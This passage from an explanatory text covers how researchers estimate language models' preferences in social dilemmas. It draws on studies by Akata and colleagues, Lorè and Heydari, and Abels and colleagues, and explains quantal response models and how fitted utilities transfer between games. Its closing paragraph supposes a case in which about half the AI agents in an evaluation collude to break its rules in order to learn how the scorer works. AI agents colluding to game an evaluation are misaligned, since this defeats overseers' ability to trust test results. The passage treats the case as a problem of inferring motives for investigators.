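These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't show that their own are inconsistent. A person with stable tastes could also make inconsistent guesses about a stranger's. But the finding is a reason not to assume that numbers from one kind of question apply to another. This matters for game theory because a player who is unsure what others will do must weigh the sizes of gains and losses, which a ranking from best to worst doesn't provide. For example, an analyst may know that a model prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection without knowing how large a risk of exploitation it would accept to get it.

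## Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers can have a language model play games to learn how much risk it accepts in order to cooperate. Games are a harder test of the fixed-utility model than questionnaires, because the analyst must predict choices that also depend on a partner.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 1,224 games against each other. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. Each game had two players, two actions and ten rounds. The prompt stated the payoffs in words, gave the number of rounds and listed both players' previous moves. The researchers scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.854, and Llama 2 lowest,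 at 0.697.

They then looked more closely at a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others, so it finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. With a partner that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80.

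Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving and selfish. They add that constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. A selfish player defects in the last round because there is no later cooperation to lose. Both players foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. But GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, and it cooperated with the constant cooperator in the last round. A player who reasoned this way would have defected both times. GPT-4 played like the reciprocator in the first section, which cooperates until its partner defects and never cooperates again.

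A fixed concern for the partner doesn't explain this behaviour either. Suppose GPT-4 values its own points plus *w* times its partner's. In the last round, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 8 + 8*w* and defecting is worth 10, so cooperation is optimal only if *w* is at least 1/4. (If GPT-4 expected its partner to defect, *w* would have to be at least 1.) In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round. Defecting in the last round is optimal only if *w* is at most 1/4. To fit both results, the analyst has to let *w* depend on whether the partner has ever defected, so utility depends on the history of play as well as on each player's points.

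The researchers also changed the order and names of the options, the units of payment, the length of the game and the story around it. GPT-4 and the partner that had defected once still cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds in all but two combinations of labels and units, both of which paid in coins. However, GPT-4 started cooperating again when it was told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

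### Predicting a partner without adjusting to it

Akata and colleagues found a clearer failure in the Battle of the Sexes, the game that Monica and Gary played in the section on poker. When both players chose the same event, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7, and when they chose different events, both earned nothing. People often take turns in this game, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in half of the rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by matching its partner in every round.

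GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When asked what its partner would do next, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third if it was only watching the game. Given a correct prediction, following the partner maximises almost any utility function, since GPT-4 then gets 7 points and its partner 10, instead of both getting nothing. Only a player spiteful enough to give up 7 points to deprive its partner of 10 would refuse. So neither a false belief nor an unusual goal convincingly explains GPT-4's choices.

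The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's choice before making its own, and GPT-4 started alternating in the fifth round. The payoffs and the partner were the same as before, so whether GPT-4 best-responded depended on whether the prompt made it predict its partner's move first.

The change also helped human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the version that predicted first scored more in the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores were about the same.

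### What newer models do

The five models in these experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and later models play differently. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma went on. In some pairings, GPT-4o cooperated more when playing in French than in Arabic or Mandarin, although the payoffs were the same.

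*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models behave similarly in competitive play, but their cooperation varies by developer and generation. A utility function fitted to one model's cooperation may therefore be wrong for its successor. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) finds that suitably calibrated models reproduce how groups of people behave in game experiments. The match is between group averages, which can look orderly even if no single player has a stable utility function.

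### The same payoffs in two stories

The same game can be described in many ways, and GPT-4o's sensitivity to language is one case of this general problem. In an earlier study, Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 make single choices in four games, each told through several stories. In one, two chief executives hold a business meeting. In another, two friends talk and look for a compromise. Each game has the same payoffs in both stories.

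Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the cooperation rates off the published charts and measured how stable each language model's play was. If p and q are the probabilities of each action under the two stories, the score is

R = 1 − D(p, q) / ln 2

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging how far p and q each lie from their midpoint. R is 1 if the story makes no difference and 0 if the language model always takes one action in the first story and the other in the second.

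The table shows how often each language model cooperated in two of the games. Applying the formula to these rates gives the scores for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | R | Prisoner's Delight, business | Prisoner's Delight, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 9% | 32% | 0.93 | 19% | 43% |
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 99% | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
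| **Llama 2** | 3% | 91% | 0.32 | 86% | 100% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also shrank every difference by 30% to be cautious, then averaged the scores over all four games. The averages were 0.97 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for Llama 2 and 0.65 for GPT-4.

Stable play isn't necessarily good play, since a program that always chose the same action would score perfectly on stability. In Prisoner's Delight, GPT-3.5 mostly defected in both stories, even though cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

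These are approximate rates for three old models and only two of the original study's five stories. They also seem to conflict with the experiments of Akata and colleagues, in which a new story made no difference to GPT-4's behaviour. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had information about its partner's earlier moves in those repeated games, while in a single choice the story was its only information about the partner. Such descriptions affect people too. In an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, the share of people who cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested a community or a market.

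### Adding the story to the utility function

A player whose utility depends only on the payoffs faces the same choice in both stories. A selfish player defects in both, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever its partner does. GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% therefore rules out a selfish maximiser, even one whose beliefs about its partner change with the story.

Beliefs matter more if the player has some concern for its partner. With the payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 again and w = 0.5, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 10 if the partner cooperates, while cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 7.5 if the partner defects. The player therefore cooperates if it thinks its partner's chance of cooperating is above 5/9. It might reasonably believe that of a friend but not of a rival executive, so its choice could change with the story even though its utility function stays the same. An experimenter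 can rule out this explanation by telling the player what its partner will do. If play still changes with the story, no utility function over payoffs alone can explain it, unless the player is indifferent between the two actions.

An analyst can always restore the fit by treating the story as part of the outcome. For example, the utility function could set w = 0 in business meetings and w = 1 among friends. The revised function still yields some predictions. A player that cares about its friends as much as itself has good reason to cooperate with them in all four games, and GPT-4 cooperated with friends at least 98.7% of the time in each.

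But the new function doesn't predict what happens in any other story. Lorè and Heydari also used an international summit, an environmental negotiation and a conversation within a team, and the analyst would have to measure w separately for each. Few real negotiations will closely match a story that somebody has already tested. Fish and colleagues found a similar problem with language models that set prices. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went.

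### Allowing for mistakes

Some variation in play may be error and have nothing to do with preferences. The simplest way to allow for this is quantal response, in which a player usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With two actions, the formula is

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ))

Δ is the expected utility of cooperating minus that of defecting, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to the difference. With λ = 0, the player cooperates half the time, and as λ grows, the player's behavior approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player responds in this way to the others' actual choice probabilities. If two selfish players have λ = 5 in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs divided by 10, each cooperates about 8.5% of the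 time in equilibrium.

This adds only one parameter to the fixed-utility model and still rules out some behaviour. For a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Δ is negative, so the player cooperates less than half the time at any positive λ. Selfishness plus random error therefore can't explain GPT-4's 99% cooperation rate among friends. It could explain GPT-3.5's rates of 9% and 32%, but only if λ or the model's expectations about its partner changed with the story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose estimating λ separately for each story to check for such changes, but don't report any estimates.

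Quantal response covers only one kind of error. A language model might also ignore later rounds or repeat its previous action regardless of the payoffs. An analyst who estimates only λ and the utility function may mistake these tendencies for preferences.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate several kinds of error at the same time as the utility function. They assume that a player values outcomes according to

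U = ( m[(1 − s)X + sY] − g|X − Y| + eE ) / 10

X is the player's own total earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the game's separate environmental result. The weight on earnings is m, and s is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. The parameter g is positive if the player dislikes inequality and negative if it likes it, and e is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, g and e add up to 1. Five more parameters describe how the player departs from maximising U.

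| Parameter | What it measures | Value for a perfect maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount factor, δ** | how much later rounds count | 1 |
| **One-step planning, ω** | how often the player considers only the current round | 0 |
| **Precision, β** | how strongly it favours better actions, like λ above | infinite |
| **Repetition, b** | how strongly it tends to repeat its last action | 0 |
| **Lapses, ε** | how often it picks an action at random | 0 |

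With 11 possible actions, the probability of action *a* is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a)] + ε/11

where p_full and p_one are the quantal-response probabilities for a player that considers all remaining rounds and one that considers only the current round. Both include the pull of the previous action.

Suppose a selfish player can contribute up to 10 tokens in the last round of a game and loses 0.4 for each token it contributes. With β = 50 and no repetition or lapses, it contributes nothing 86% of the time. If it picks at random in a tenth of its choices, that share falls to 79%.

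A low contribution in an earlier round is harder to interpret because the player may not care about its partner, may discount the future or may plan only one step ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference to keep every combination of parameters that explains the choices reasonably well, weighted by its probability. They start with a mild presumption that the player maximises utility, and the estimates move away from this only if the choices provide evidence against it.

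### Three dilemmas and 24 personas

The experiments used three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played against a scripted partner for one to five rounds. In every round, both players had 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but also paid the partner, and the two amounts together came to more than one.
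- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players might lose some or all of the tokens they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse, and each unit of effort earned less as total effort rose.

The prompt stated the partner's rule, such as "copy the other player's last choice", which removed most of the uncertainty about beliefs that complicated the comparison between business partners and friends. The researchers also varied the stakes so that different motives favoured different actions. In some public goods games, for instance, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment.

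Each language model played both without instructions about its priorities and in 24 personas. One persona cared only about its own earnings, another only about the environment, and another wanted the gap between the players to be as large as possible. Each model also took 15 choice tests with and without a persona, ten of which were established tests from earlier research. For example, it divided money with a passive recipient, or chose between tokens for itself and a donation to an environmental cause.

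### Generous in tests and selfish in games

Without a persona, the language models appeared to have different preferences in the choice tests and the games. In the tests, all three models gave the recipient's earnings about the same weight as their own (s was about 0.5), but in every game s was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in the tests and much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

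The gap persisted in the last round, where all three language models earned more for themselves in every game than the tests predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Poor planning doesn't explain this, because there are no later rounds to plan for. A player with a known partner then faces almost the same choice as in a test with a passive recipient. For example, if each contributed token returns 0.6 to the player and 0.7 to its partner, the player loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.7 for each token given. A player with s = 0.5 should give everything, and one with s = 0 nothing.

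The language models may follow different rules of thumb, such as "share fairly" when a question is about dividing money and "earn points" when the prompt describes a game. Abels and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the effect of stories on older models.

The estimated weights were more similar across settings when the models were given personas. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the choice tests. The table shows average estimates for some of the instructions.

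| Intended weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner's share s = 0** | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Partner's share s = 1** | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| **Earnings m = 1** | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| **Inequality g = −0.5** | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| **Environment e = 0** | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Environment e = 1** | 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 | 0.95 |

(The three figures in the last row are for the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games.) Extreme instructions mostly had the intended effect, but finer distinctions were often lost. Personas meant to give earnings a weight of 1/3 or 1/2 had average estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48, respectively, in the games. A user who asks an agent to balance several goals can't assume that it will apply the intended proportions.

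### Carrying a fitted model to another game

Abels and colleagues then tested transfer by fitting the utility function and the error parameters in one game and using them unchanged to predict choices in another. For comparison, they used a perfect maximiser with the weights that the persona's instructions were meant to convey.

Three language models and six ordered pairs of games give 18 comparisons. The fitted model generally predicted the chosen action at least as well as the perfect maximiser did. It did slightly worse on Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma, and on Muse's choices in the public goods game when the fit came from the common-pool dilemma. The fitted model also assigned a higher probability to the observed choices in every comparison. This is weaker evidence for the fitted model than it seems, because the perfect maximiser gives almost no probability to any action except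 the one it predicts, so each wrong prediction greatly lowers its score.

Data from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. In that game, contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and players can avoid a shared loss, as in the common-pool dilemma. Predictions of overall results, such as each player's earnings, were less reliable. For all three language models, they were worse than the perfect maximiser's when data from the common-pool dilemma were used to predict results in the public goods game.

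Within a single game, a model that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect maximisation generally predicted new choices less well than the full model, which included error parameters. The strict fixed-utility model therefore leaves out something that helps prediction, even when its weights are estimated from the language model's own play.

The transfer results give some support to a looser version of the fixed-utility model, but they don't show that the utility function was responsible for the successful transfer. The researchers transferred the preferences and the error parameters together, so a shared tendency to repeat actions or to choose inconsistently could account for some of the success. The accuracy figures also come only from personas, whose instructions were the same in all three games and gave the language model a common goal that it might otherwise have lacked.

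The experiment also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would hold if these were worded differently. Partners followed simple, disclosed rules, and the games were short. Abels and colleagues note that with unknown or adaptive partners, an analyst would also need to model the player's expectations, because a wrong expectation might otherwise be mistaken for a preference.

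### Inferring a motive after an incident

Investigators may also have to infer agents' goals from an event that nobody designed as an experiment. Suppose about half of the agents in an evaluation work together to break its rules, and investigators conclude from the messages that these agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If all the agents ran on one model, only chance or differences in what each had seen or been told could explain why some joined and others didn't. If they ran on several models, differences between the models could also explain it. In either case, the investigators have inferred the motive from a single event. To test it, they would need to check whether such agents lose interest once they know how the scorer works.
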